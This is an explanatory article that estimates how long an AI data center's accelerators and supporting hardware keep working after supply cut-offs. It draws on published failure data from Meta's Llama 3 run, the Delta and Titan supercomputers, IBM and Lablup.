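# How long an AI data center keeps working without new chips, parts or maintenance

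## What is cut off, and what counts as still working

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Its owner relies on outside companies for new chips, spare parts, software fixes and often repair staff. If those companies stopped supplying it, its computing power would stop growing at once, but the machines already installed would keep running. The data center would lose computing power only as fast as those machines failed and stayed broken.

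People confuse the two because the industry grows so fast that standing still looks like decline. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that newly added capacity was doubling every nine months. A project frozen through a year like 2025 would finish it with a third of its former share of the world total, even if all its machines still ran. That loss of position is serious for a company racing its rivals, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work the machines can do.

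Suppliers, or governments with power over them, might try to restrain a leading AI project by refusing to sell to it. Whether that would work depends partly on how soon the refusal would harm the project, and published estimates range from weeks to decades.

### From the chip to the power line

The basic unit of an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, together with its attached memory. In Nvidia's GB200 system, each server is a tray holding four accelerators, two ordinary processors, some network cards and a few storage drives. The servers sit in a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to Nvidia's guide to the system, *Hardware*, one rack holds 18 servers and nine trays of switches, and copper cabling at the back lets all 72 accelerators exchange data directly. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*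 lists the rack's power draw as about 120 kilowatts, and that of its GB300 successor as up to 142. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about 10 kilowatts as common for a rack in a data center that does no AI work.

A second network connects the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. This network adds many small parts. In NVIDIA's reference design *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, 4,608 accelerators need 100 switches and 9,216 cables.

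Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the processors and carries most of that heat away, while fans blow air over the network cards and drives. The coolant then passes through a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, filters and a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the building's water. Chillers, which are large refrigerators, then move the heat to the outside air. Some chillers work with towers that evaporate water and so need a steady water supply. Others reuse nearly all their water. At its Fairwater site near Atlanta, Microsoft fills a closed loop once and expects the fill to last six years or more (*Infinite scale*, 2025).

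Power arrives from the grid or an on-site plant, and transformers step its voltage down. In many designs it then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load for seconds or minutes if the supply fails, while diesel generators start. Power shelves in each rack convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and a metal bar distributes it to the trays. Backup power differs a good deal between sites. Epoch AI found 238 emergency diesel generators in the plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic. Microsoft chose a very reliable grid connection for its Atlanta site and gave the accelerators neither UPS nor generators.

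Every accelerator depends on the pumps, cables and transformers around it. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators use only about 41% of a site's power at peak. The rest is split almost evenly between other computing equipment and the cooling, lighting and conversion losses. By the same estimate, a site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the average demand of Seattle, has room for about 4,400 to 5,200 racks of this kind, or 320,000 to 375,000 accelerators.

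### Four grades of cut-off

A cut-off is the moment from which a site receives no more of some stated thing. What that thing is changes the answer more than almost any other assumption. Four grades cover the main cases, and each includes the ones above it:

1. A chip cut-off. No new accelerators arrive, either for expansion or to replace dead ones. Fans, pumps, drives and firmware still do.
2. A parts cut-off. Nothing physical arrives, down to filters and coolant. Technicians can use what is in the storeroom, or take working parts from a broken machine to mend another, which engineers call cannibalization.
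3. A support cut-off. The manufacturers' engineers no longer visit, diagnose faults from afar or issue software and firmware updates.
4. A staff cut-off. Nobody works on site.

The grades matter because faults differ in what it takes to fix them. Many are only interruptions, in which a job stops and a restart or reset brings the machine back. Software can often do this with nobody in the room. A repair needs a person but no new part, such as cleaning a connector or pushing a loose card back into its slot. A replacement needs a person and a part from stock. A parts cut-off limits replacements to the stock on hand but doesn't affect restarts, resets or repairs. A staff cut-off ends both repairs and replacements, even if parts are in stock.

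The base case assumes that electricity from outside keeps flowing and nobody attacks the site. Without outside electricity, the answer would often depend only on backup power. A site with no backup would stop when the grid failed, and one with generators would stop when its diesel ran out.

### How much output counts

"Still working" is vague unless a number defines it. For example, a site might have 10,000 accelerators, with 5% failing permanently each year. The 5% is a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The example assumes that nobody replaces failed accelerators, the failure rate stays constant, and the remaining accelerators all stay usable.

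| What "still working" means | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Full capacity | about 17 hours |
| At least 90% of capacity | about 2 years |
| Able to run one job that needs 8,000 accelerators | about 4.4 years |
| At least 50% of capacity | about 13.5 years |

The machines are the same in every row, and the longest answer is about 7,000 times the shortest. Two analysts could agree on every fact about this site and still tell a government opposite things. (The bottom row is also the least believable, since few people would expect the failure rate to hold still for 13 years.)

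Endurance is the time from the cut-off until output falls below a stated share of its starting level. An endurance figure must give both the grade of cut-off and the threshold, as in "two years at 90% under a parts cut-off". Output means what the machines can deliver together, so an intact accelerator in a rack with no coolant counts as zero. The job-size measure suits training one large model, which needs many accelerators at once. The percentages suit the everyday use of finished models, which operators can divide among many small groups of machines.

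### Failure rates and survival

The annual failure rate is the share of parts that fail in a year. If 20 out of 1,000 fans fail in a year, the rate is 2%. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, leaves the engineer and the customer to decide what counts as a failure. Their choice can change the rate considerably. *Disk failures in the real world*, a 2007 paper by Schroeder and Gibson, examined records covering about 100,000 hard drives. The manufacturers' datasheets implied that at most 0.88% would fail in a year, but operators commonly replaced 2 to 4% a year. Part of that gap comes from different definitions of failure, since one manufacturer reported finding no fault in 43% of the drives that customers returned. A site that couldn't buy more drives would presumably keep many drives like these in service.

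A survival curve shows the share of parts still working at each age if nobody replaces those that fail. If 5% of the survivors fail each year, 95% of the original parts survive the first year, 90% the second and 77% the fifth. If survivors fail at a constant rate *h*, the share left after time *t* is *S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*). When the rate changes with age, the accumulated total of *h* up to that age replaces *ht*. NIST distinguishes systems that operators restore with new parts from populations whose members "dwindle over time until all have eventually failed". A data center is the first kind while it can get parts, but after a cut-off it becomes the second kind as its spares run out.

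The failure rate usually changes with age. It tends to be high for the first weeks or months, as manufacturing defects appear, then low and level for years, then rising as materials wear out. Plotted over a product's life, the rate looks like a bathtub. Human death rates follow the same pattern. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 2025 rates per 100,000 people of 533 for infants under one, 14 for children aged 5 to 14, and 12,788 for people aged 85 and over.

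Real hardware follows the bathtub curve only loosely. The storage company Backblaze reports in *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* that about 1.3% of its drives fail in their first year, and that the rate peaks at 4.25% a year at an age of ten years and three months. In its 2021 data, the peak was 14.24%, at seven years and nine months. Backblaze also retires many drives that still work, which may hide some of the wear-out. Schroeder and Gibson found no level stretch in their older drives, whose replacement rate climbed steadily with age. Texas Instruments' glossary *Reliability terminology* treats the curve as a visual aid, because companies rarely have enough data to draw a true one for a given product. The age of the machines at the cut-off is still important, because a site that loses its suppliers in its first months has its early failures still to come, while one that loses them in year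 six may have few years of level failure rates left.

### Why 50 years between failures is not a 50-year life

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total operating time of a population divided by the number of failures in it. If 100 chips run for a year and two fail, the MTBF is 50 years, even though no chip was observed for more than a year. The figure is the inverse of a 2% annual failure rate, and it describes the level middle of the bathtub curve. It doesn't show when wear-out begins, which Texas Instruments treats as the end of a product's lifetime.

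By the same calculation, American children aged 5 to 14, who die at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, have an "MTBF" of about 7,100 years. They won't live that long because the death rate rises as they age. The trade magazine Power Systems Design gives an example from electronics. A standard prediction method gives a certain type of capacitor an MTBF of 36 million hours (about 4,100 years) at 105°C, but the manufacturer's own curves for that temperature may show a life of under 10,000 hours (less than 14 months).

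Even if chips never wore out, only 37% of those with a 50-year MTBF would still be working after 50 years. A fleet of 100,000 such chips would have 2,000 failures a year, or about one every four and a half hours.

Accounting lifetimes cause a similar confusion. In its model of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI bases the lifespan of servers on the periods over which companies write off the servers' value. Those periods reflect when an owner expects to replace a machine, often because a better one is on sale. An owner who couldn't buy a better machine would keep using the old one.

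### When failures are linked

Redundancy is installed capacity beyond what a site needs, and engineers write N+1 for one extra unit. Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) lists a large coolant distribution unit (CDU) with N+1 pumps, so any one pump can stop without loss of cooling. While parts are still arriving, technicians can restore the redundancy by replacing the dead pump. After a parts cut-off, once the spares are gone, each failure reduces it permanently. Suppose either of two pumps can provide all the cooling needed, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a year. The chance that both are dead is 1% after one year and about 17% after five. Such a system stays at full output for a long time and then loses it all at once.

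How much capacity a failure removes depends on the failure domain, the group of machines that stops working when one part in it fails. A failed server board disables four accelerators. A fault in the switch trays can affect all 72 in a rack. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that if some of those trays reboot during a certain kind of job, operators may have to cut power to the whole rack to recover its accelerators. The Supermicro CDU serves up to eight racks, or 576 accelerators. The larger the domain, the less likely it is that a job needing every accelerator in it can keep running. If each accelerator independently has a 95% chance of surviving the year, the chance that all 72 in a rack survive is 0.95^72, or about 2.5%. How much of the rack remains useful then depends heavily on whether software can work around the failed accelerators.

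That multiplication assumes that each part fails independently. Common-cause failures, in which one event or defect disables many machines at once, break the assumption. Backblaze points out that a company that buys drives in bulk can have many fail if the model is bad. Schroeder and Gibson describe a site that replaced 11,000 drives after a lubricant broke down, and they exclude those drives from their failure statistics. In a milder case, Google Cloud's *Known issues* lists two firmware faults that can interrupt work on machines with Nvidia B200 accelerators that have run for more than 65 days, and recommends a reset at least every 60 days. A reset is easy, but Nvidia identified the faults. After a support cut-off, the site's own staff would have to find the cause, possibly while thousands of machines that had all started in the same week were stopping together.

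## How often accelerators fail, and how often they fail for good

Published failure rates for AI accelerators range from under 1% a year to over 100%, mostly because people count different things as failures. A single table of "GPU failures" may include a chip that froze and worked again after a reset, a chip that came loose from its connector, and a chip that will never start again. An estimate of how long a data center will keep working needs separate rates for these interruptions, repairs and replacements.

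| Rate | Typical case | When the loss becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption rate | A control processor on the chip stops responding until a reset | When neither staff nor software can restart the machine |
| Repair rate | A chip has a loose connection to its board | After a staff cut-off |
| Replacement rate | A chip no longer starts | When the stock of that part runs out |

Operators already sort faults roughly this way. When an Nvidia accelerator has a problem, its driver software records a numbered error code called an XID. Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, lists remedies for seven of these codes in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Three need only a restart of the program, three a reset of the chip, and one a reboot of the server. None of the seven by itself calls for a new chip. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the six levels Huawei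 uses to grade faults in its own accelerators. The lowest level needs no action, and at the highest the system stops using the chip altogether.

Many published failure rates don't separate permanent failures from those a reset can fix. According to vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the daily hardware failure rate in the phone maker's cluster of several thousand GPUs was 2% at first. Engineers cut it to 0.1% by working on recurring problems such as memory errors and invalid calculations. If the failures had all been permanent, the initial rate would have disabled half the cluster in five weeks. Even 0.1% a day adds up to 37% a year. Hoffman and Smith, two NVIDIA engineers, wrote in the abstract of *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that with more than 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". This is true if 0.01% of the chips fail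 each day, or 3.7% a year. That figure is little use for planning for a cut-off unless we also know how many of those chips a reset would fix.

Maintenance records have the same problem. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, sorted the repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs and attributed 41% to hardware, 46% to software, and 13% to the building and its environment. Counting every ticket as a hardware fault would more than double the number of hardware faults, and some of those faults may not have needed a new part.

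### How Meta's Llama 3 run becomes "9% a year"

In 2024 Meta trained a large model, Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 H100s, the Nvidia generation between the A100 and the Blackwell chips in the GB200. Over 54 days of that run, the job stopped 466 times (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for instance to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

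Meta blamed 148 of the unexpected stops on a "faulty GPU" and 72 on the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips packaged with the processor. The remainder included 54 software bugs, 35 faults in network switches or cables, and 32 cases of unplanned maintenance. (The paper gives the faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only 95%, so the counts are probably right.)

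The two GPU categories make 220 stops. Scaling them up to a year gives

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1%.

The 220 are stopped jobs, so they don't mean that 9% of H100s die each year. One bad chip can be counted several times, because it can stop a job, pass its checks, return to work and stop the job again. In Lablup's records, for example, ten GPU failures with known error codes came from only seven servers. One of those servers failed three times in six weeks, and another failed twice in a day.

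Meta's table also lists what caused the stops but not how each was fixed, so it doesn't show how many of the 220 chips worked again after a reset. Automation handled nearly all the stops, and the job needed significant manual intervention only three times. More than three machines may have broken, though, because software can move a job to healthy servers and leave the bad one for a technician to look at later. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that faulty GPU computation caused only 7.4% of interruptions in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, after engineers had dealt with particular failure modes and begun isolating malfunctioning chips aggressively.

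### Errors on the Delta supercomputer

Better evidence on permanent failures comes from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer that researchers use for science and AI. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. They searched the system logs for serious error codes and merged identical errors from the same chip that came within five seconds of each other. They then checked which jobs had failed within 20 seconds of an error.

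*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by much the same team, uses different data and reaches some different findings. It covers 855 days, includes the machine's testing phase, and adds 400 A40s, a less powerful type of GPU. Its H100 data cover only the first months after installation. Its main finding was that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. With more H100 data, the later paper identified memory as the H100's weak point. The figures here come from the later paper unless the text names the preprint.

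| Event | A100s (895 days) | H100s (146 days) | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory access, often from a bug in a user's program | 8,863 | 1,737 | Restart the program |
| Control processor on the chip fails to respond | 3,857 | 3 | Reset the chip or reboot the server |
| Error on the link between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 | Reset, or work by an engineer |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | Reset, which swaps in spare memory |
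| Server can no longer reach the chip | 10 | 0 | Reset, or work by an engineer |
| Chip replaced | 4 | 2 | New chip |

The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors of all types, or about 13.5 per chip per year. Over the same period, Delta's engineers replaced only four A100s, about one for every 3,700 errors.

Error totals don't show how many chips are bad. In the preprint's data, one GPU produced about 99% of the 38,905 memory errors that the chips had failed to contain, and about 60% of all the errors in the study. During the testing phase, one such error continued for 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the chip.

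In the standard recovery on Delta, the scheduler stops sending a server new jobs and lets the current ones finish. Engineers then reboot the server, which uses no spare parts, and run a health check. If the server passes, it returns to service. Otherwise, they test the GPU further and replace it if necessary. Recovery took an average of 0.88 hours for the A100 servers and 2.2 hours for the H100 servers, though single cases ranged from two minutes to 23 hours.

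Availability is the share of time that a server is usable. It equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean recovery time. In the preprint, servers averaged 67 hours between errors and 0.3 hours to recover, which gives an availability of 99.5%, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. In the later paper, availability is 99.4% for A100 servers and 99.3% for H100 servers. All these figures count every serious error as an outage, so they somewhat understate availability.

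The preprint also projects that large jobs would need 5–20% extra capacity. This comes from a simulated month-long job on 800 GPUs that stops unless every one of them is available, with a 1% chance of a GPU failure each hour. The job needed 160 extra GPUs, or 20%, if recovery took 40 minutes, and 5% if it took five minutes. In the later paper, Cui and colleagues simulated a job on all 608 H100s, which needed 5% extra with a recovery time of 2.2 hours and 2% with five minutes. These extra chips replace machines that are temporarily out of service, so a cut-off site that can still reboot its servers can keep using the same reserve indefinitely, apart from the few chips that fail permanently.

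### Six dead chips

The replacement rate is the number of replacements divided by the chips' total running time. The 448 A100s ran for 895 days, or about 1,098 chip-years, and four were replaced, a rate of 0.36% a year. The H100s ran for 243 chip-years and two were replaced, a rate of 0.82% a year. The four replaced A100s had failed to start, while the two replaced H100s had uncorrectable memory errors and had run out of usable spare memory.

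Six deaths are too few to estimate the rates precisely. If chips die independently at a constant rate, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, which gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.1–0.9% a year for the A100s and 0.1–3.0% for the H100s. The apparent gap between the two generations could easily be luck. If both had the same true rate, the H100s would still account for two or more of the six deaths about 30% of the time.

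Delta's chips were also under fairly little strain. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s (20% in the preprint, when some H100s were getting no jobs). Liquid cooling held their mean temperatures at about 40°C and 37°C. In the training run that Lablup analyzed, utilization stayed above 99% between checkpoints, the regular pauses to save progress. A cluster that uses its chips that heavily may lose them faster than Delta did.

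The figures also leave out early permanent failures, because Delta's engineers tested the machine heavily and replaced defective hardware before normal operation began. The preprint includes that testing phase. It reports double-bit memory errors in six of the 848 A40s and A100s, mostly during testing, and its authors think engineers probably replaced those chips. A site that lost its suppliers before finishing this kind of testing might therefore lose roughly an extra 0.7% of its chips at the start.

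Even with these reservations, Delta's data suggests that most of the GPU problems that interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training did not require a new chip. Meta's 16,384 chips ran for a total of about 2,400 chip-years in 54 days. At Delta's H100 rate, around 20 of them would have needed replacing, or 72 at the top of the confidence interval. The higher figure is about a third of the 220 stops that Meta attributed to GPUs and their memory.

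### Spare rows in the memory

Many memory faults don't cost a chip because the chip carries spare memory. Accelerators store extra check bits with their data, and this error-correcting code can fix a single wrong bit automatically. Two wrong bits together are beyond it. On A100s and H100s, such an uncorrectable error starts a process called row remapping:

1. The chip detects the error, and the driver marks one of the memory's spare rows to take the place of the faulty one.
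2. Until the swap happens, the driver puts the affected area of memory off limits. It also stops any program that was using the bad data, so that the error doesn't spread.
3. At the next reset, the hardware makes the swap. The chip is then as good as before, with one spare fewer.

An A100 or H100 can remap up to 512 faulty memory rows to spare ones. The limit is the same for both chips, although Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and its A100s have 40. Each bank, or section, of memory has its own spares, so one bank can run out while others have plenty. Lablup reports that eight remappings for uncorrectable errors in one bank set a failure flag, after which the chip needs replacing.

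Spare rows can't be replenished, but on most chips they should last. Delta's H100s averaged one uncorrectable memory error per chip every ten years, and its A100s one every 32 years. If the errors were spread evenly, hardly any chip would use up its spares. But remapping failed for eight of the H100s' 24 uncorrectable errors, so the errors were presumably concentrated in a few bad areas. All 34 remappings on the A100s succeeded. When remapping fails, the driver can sometimes keep the chip usable by avoiding the bad area. Together, remapping and avoidance kept an H100 usable after 92% of uncorrectable errors.

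Older chips handled memory errors less well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer used Volta GPUs, which came before the A100 and had no row remapping. They could retire at most 64 areas of memory, and an uncorrectable error stopped the user's job and required resetting the chip. Cui and colleagues therefore decline to compare Delta's error rates with Summit's. Estimates based on Summit's memory errors would overstate how fragile newer chips are.

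Remapping counts can also give some warning of a permanent failure. On one B200, a Blackwell chip, Lablup saw remappings for correctable errors build up to 254 over 55 days, most of them in one week. The chip reported no error code, but the server stopped recognizing it and the operators replaced it. Nvidia advises that operators can ignore correctable errors. At ByteDance, a prediction system that Sun and colleagues built caught 42% of remapping failures in a test on past data, typically 22 hours ahead, which is enough time to move the work elsewhere but doesn't save the chip.

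### Silent data corruption

Row remapping works only on errors that the chip detects. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, so it isn't counted as a failure even though its output may be worthless.

Meta attributed only six of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption. In the later job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. If those servers held eight chips each, retiring all seven would have reduced the job's capacity by less than 0.2%, but finding the cause of each interruption took from several hours to several days.

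*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty on IBM's cluster, where training sometimes carried on normally after memory corruption until the logs showed that the model was getting worse. Nvidia's two quicker diagnostic levels missed the fault. The third found it but needed the GPU to itself, so IBM runs that test automatically on idle machines. After a support cut-off, a site can keep running the tests it already has, but it would have to diagnose anything they miss on its own. For each suspect chip, it would have to choose between losing some capacity and trusting results that may be wrong.

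### IBM's server crashes

Gershon and colleagues are also the source of the highest monthly failure figure in common use. In IBM's Vela cluster, where each server has eight A100s, about 2% of servers crashed in an average month over two years, and 5% in the worst month. Li and colleagues cite this work when they say that 2–5% of nodes have hardware failures each month, which makes the average and the worst month look like the ends of a normal range.

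The main cause of the crashes was the board that holds the eight GPUs. Less often, the links or switches connecting the GPUs failed. In both cases IBM had to take the machine out of the cluster, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it. Failed memory modules in the server were easier to deal with, because IBM's own staff could swap them. The most frequent problem, which isn't included in the 2%, was that connections inside the servers dropped to a lower speed without causing a crash. A reset fixed at least 95% of these cases.

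At 2% a month, IBM had about 24 crashes a year for every 100 servers. Delta's A100 replacement rate implies about three dead chips a year in 100 eight-chip servers. IBM used the same generation of chip, so dead accelerators probably explain only a small part of its crashes, even allowing for harder use. The rest would come from boards, links, switches, memory modules and faults that left no permanent damage. A server whose board has failed delivers nothing, even if all eight of its chips still work. IBM's crash rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast chips die, but a reasonable indication of how fast a site could lose the use of them if nobody repaired its servers.

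### Blackwell and other new hardware

There is less data on newer accelerators. Lablup tracked 504 B200s in 63 servers for 55 days in late 2025. Its most detailed count lists 21 failures, of which 13 were GPU hardware failures, four were servers that had slowed down and four had unknown causes. The 13 hardware failures are equivalent to about 17 per 100 GPUs a year, nearly twice the Llama 3 rate. They include errors that clear when the program is restarted, so this rate too mostly reflects interruptions rather than permanent failures.

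Lablup describes the replacement of one chip, the B200 with the 254 remapped rows. If no others were replaced, the replacement rate was 1.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to about 7%. The record is too short to show whether Blackwell chips or H100s last longer.

Hardware that is new to its operators can be much less reliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with accelerators early in their life, reports that a cluster of more than 1,600 of them averaged 5.52 disruptions a day during initial deployment, or roughly 1.25 per accelerator per year. Restoring a faulty server could take a day or more. A site cut off at this stage would be left with problems that the manufacturer's engineers had not yet solved.

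None of these studies covers Google's TPUs, so applying their rates to a TPU cluster would be a guess.

### How long until 10% is gone

A constant loss rate *h* converts directly into a time. Setting the survival curve e^(−*ht*) equal to 0.9 and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1/0.9) / *h* ≈ 0.105 / *h*.

| Loss rate | Where it comes from | Time to 90% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% a year | Chips replaced on Delta | 26 years |
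| 2% a year | A higher rate that Delta's H100 data can't rule out | 5.3 years |
| 9% a year | Llama 3 stops blamed on GPUs or their memory | 14 months |
| 2% a month | IBM's server crashes in an average month, none repaired | 5.3 months |
| 5% a month | IBM's server crashes in the worst month, none repaired | 2.1 months |

The figure in the top row is about 150 times the one in the bottom row, but the two are largely compatible because they count different kinds of failure. A site could replace 0.4% of its accelerators a year and also have 2% of its servers crash each month. The kind of failure counted makes more difference here than the roughly ninefold statistical uncertainty in Delta's A100 rate.

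If parts are cut off but staff remain on site, the replacement rate is the right one to use for accelerators, so the top two rows apply. The 26-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, because Delta's oldest data cover two and a half years and the formula doesn't account for wear-out. Still, the result suggests that random permanent chip failures alone would take years to remove a tenth of a cluster.

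Without staff, accelerators that need hands-on repair stay out of service, as do those that need replacing. None of these studies cleanly measures the repair rate, but Delta's records give a rough indication. Servers there lost contact with an A100 ten times, an error that often comes from a loose connection. If all ten cases had needed a technician, repairs and replacements together would come to 1.3% a year, and the time until only 90% of accelerators still worked would fall to about eight years.

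The loss rate also depends on how many accelerators a single failure takes out of use. If one dead chip disables a four-accelerator server, the loss rate is four times as high, and 26 years falls to 6.6. With eight accelerators per server, it falls to 3.3. Software that can use the surviving chips would make up most of the difference.

The Llama 3 row describes a site that discards every chip that stops a job, which no operator short of chips would do. The IBM rows are more realistic than they look. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve so that a large job can always restart at full size, and it refills the reserve by adding or fixing machines. Without repairs, crashes at the average rate would use up that reserve in about five months. A cut-off site's reserve could last longer if its own staff were able to repair the boards that IBM mostly left to the vendor.

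## How accelerators age, and what gentler use gains

Accelerators would last for decades if their failure rate stayed constant, but the rate rises once they start to wear out. It is hard to find out when that happens, because many published "lifetimes" of AI chips describe how long a chip earns money or stays on a company's books.

### Three lifetimes

A chip's physical lifetime ends when it stops working and nobody can fix it. Its economic lifetime ends when it no longer earns enough to cover its costs. Its accounting lifetime is the period over which the owner spreads the chip's purchase price in the company's accounts.

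Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic lifetime of AI hardware at about three years. By his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of over $4,400 in its fourth. The chip still works in its fourth year, but it loses money because newer chips do much more calculation with the same electricity.

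The large cloud companies use accounting lifetimes of five or six years. The investor Michael Burry says this is too long and will lead them to understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That dispute is about profits, and neither position depends on chips failing. Carbon accounts use a similar convention. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) spreads the emissions from making each TPU over six years.

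After a chip cut-off, the owner can't upgrade, so only the physical lifetime limits how long the site can keep working.

### Where "one to three years" comes from

A widely repeated claim is that data-center GPUs physically last one to three years. It comes from a 2024 social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor, quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google's parent company, Alphabet, who thought that under constant heavy use "the lifespan will be three years at most". Shilov brought the claim to a wider audience in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, but noted that the news site Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's identity.

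In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the quotation further back. The screenshot resembled others that Tech Fund had credited to Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. Goedecke points out that such experts have a reason to sound confident, and that someone who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have given it.

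The only failure data in Shilov's article point the other way. Shilov took the 9% a year implied by Meta's Llama 3 run and multiplied it by three, which gives 27% of GPUs failing in three years. Even if every one of those failures were permanent, almost three-quarters of the chips would outlive the supposed maximum. (Shilov thinks failures probably become more common after the first year, but gives no figures for that.)

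### Old chips still in use

Operators report using much older chips. In October 2025 Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs had "100 percent utilization", according to the transcript in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*. The ages fit Google's records, since Jouppi and colleagues date the second and third TPU generations to 2017 and 2018.

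Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has used A100s for years. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reports that its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server except after a breakdown or at the end of its life. In August 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave's chief executive also said that prices for older chips were as high as years ago, or higher, which suggests that even Brightman's three-year economic lifetime may be too short while chips are scarce.

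These statements rule out three years as a maximum, but they don't show what share of chips survives to each age. Full utilization means customers want the TPUs that still work, and Google hasn't said how many have failed. Garman's exception for breakdowns excludes the failures that matter after a cut-off. The CoreWeave contract is a promise about the future, and Nvidia made A100s until 2024, so some of the chips could be only five years old in 2029. All three companies also gain if investors believe chips last, and all three could get spare parts.

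### The Titan supercomputer

The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from late 2012 to August 2019, mostly for scientific simulation. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per server. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. It tracks two kinds of failure, double-bit memory errors and a server losing contact with its GPU. If engineers removed a GPU that still worked, the paper's statistical method, Kaplan–Meier estimation, counts it as a survivor until its removal and leaves it out afterward.

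Survival depended strongly on position. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom and warmed as it rose. GPUs in the top cage failed more often than those below. By Goedecke's reading of the study's survival chart, more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90% in the best-placed positions in that cage and above 60% in the highest ones. If the loss rate is constant, 90% survival over six years means losing 1.8% a year, and 60% survival means losing 8.5% a year. Losing the first 10% would take six years at the lower rate and 15 months at the higher one.

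Positions in Titan differed in workload as well as heat, because the scheduler gave some of them more work than others. Ostrouchov and colleagues linked reliability to both cooling and scheduling, so the study doesn't show exactly how much each degree shortened the accelerators' lives.

Most of Titan's GPUs in well-cooled positions lasted more than six years, even though many of them had a serious manufacturing defect. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, describes how the defect emerged. For its first two and a half years, Titan had one failure a week, when engineers had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day. Engineers from Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Cray, which built the machine, did not find the cause until late 2016.

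The fault was in a small resistor on the circuit board, not in the GPU chips themselves. The resistor lacked protection against sulfur. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that silver sulfide formed on it and broke the circuit. The damage was permanent, so engineers had to replace the whole GPU module. It could happen even to an idle GPU, because a current through the resistor was enough to cause it.

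By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X. At first the laboratory had too few replacements, so it used an Nvidia model to pick the GPUs most likely to fail, based on their age, location and exposure to heat. At the peak the model was over 90% accurate. Nvidia and its partners eventually found or made more GPUs, and by July 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 9,500, half of those in the machine.

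A site without suppliers couldn't have done that. If 12 servers had failed each day without replacement, Titan would have lost a tenth of its capacity in about five months because of one cheap component, however long the chips themselves could have lasted.

Titan's early record is also a reason for caution about newer chips. Titan's 18,688 GPUs at first had one failure a week, or about 0.3% a year, which is close to the replacement rate of Delta's A100s. A projection of Titan's endurance from its first two years would have been badly wrong, and Delta's A100 data stop at roughly the age at which Titan's failures began to climb.

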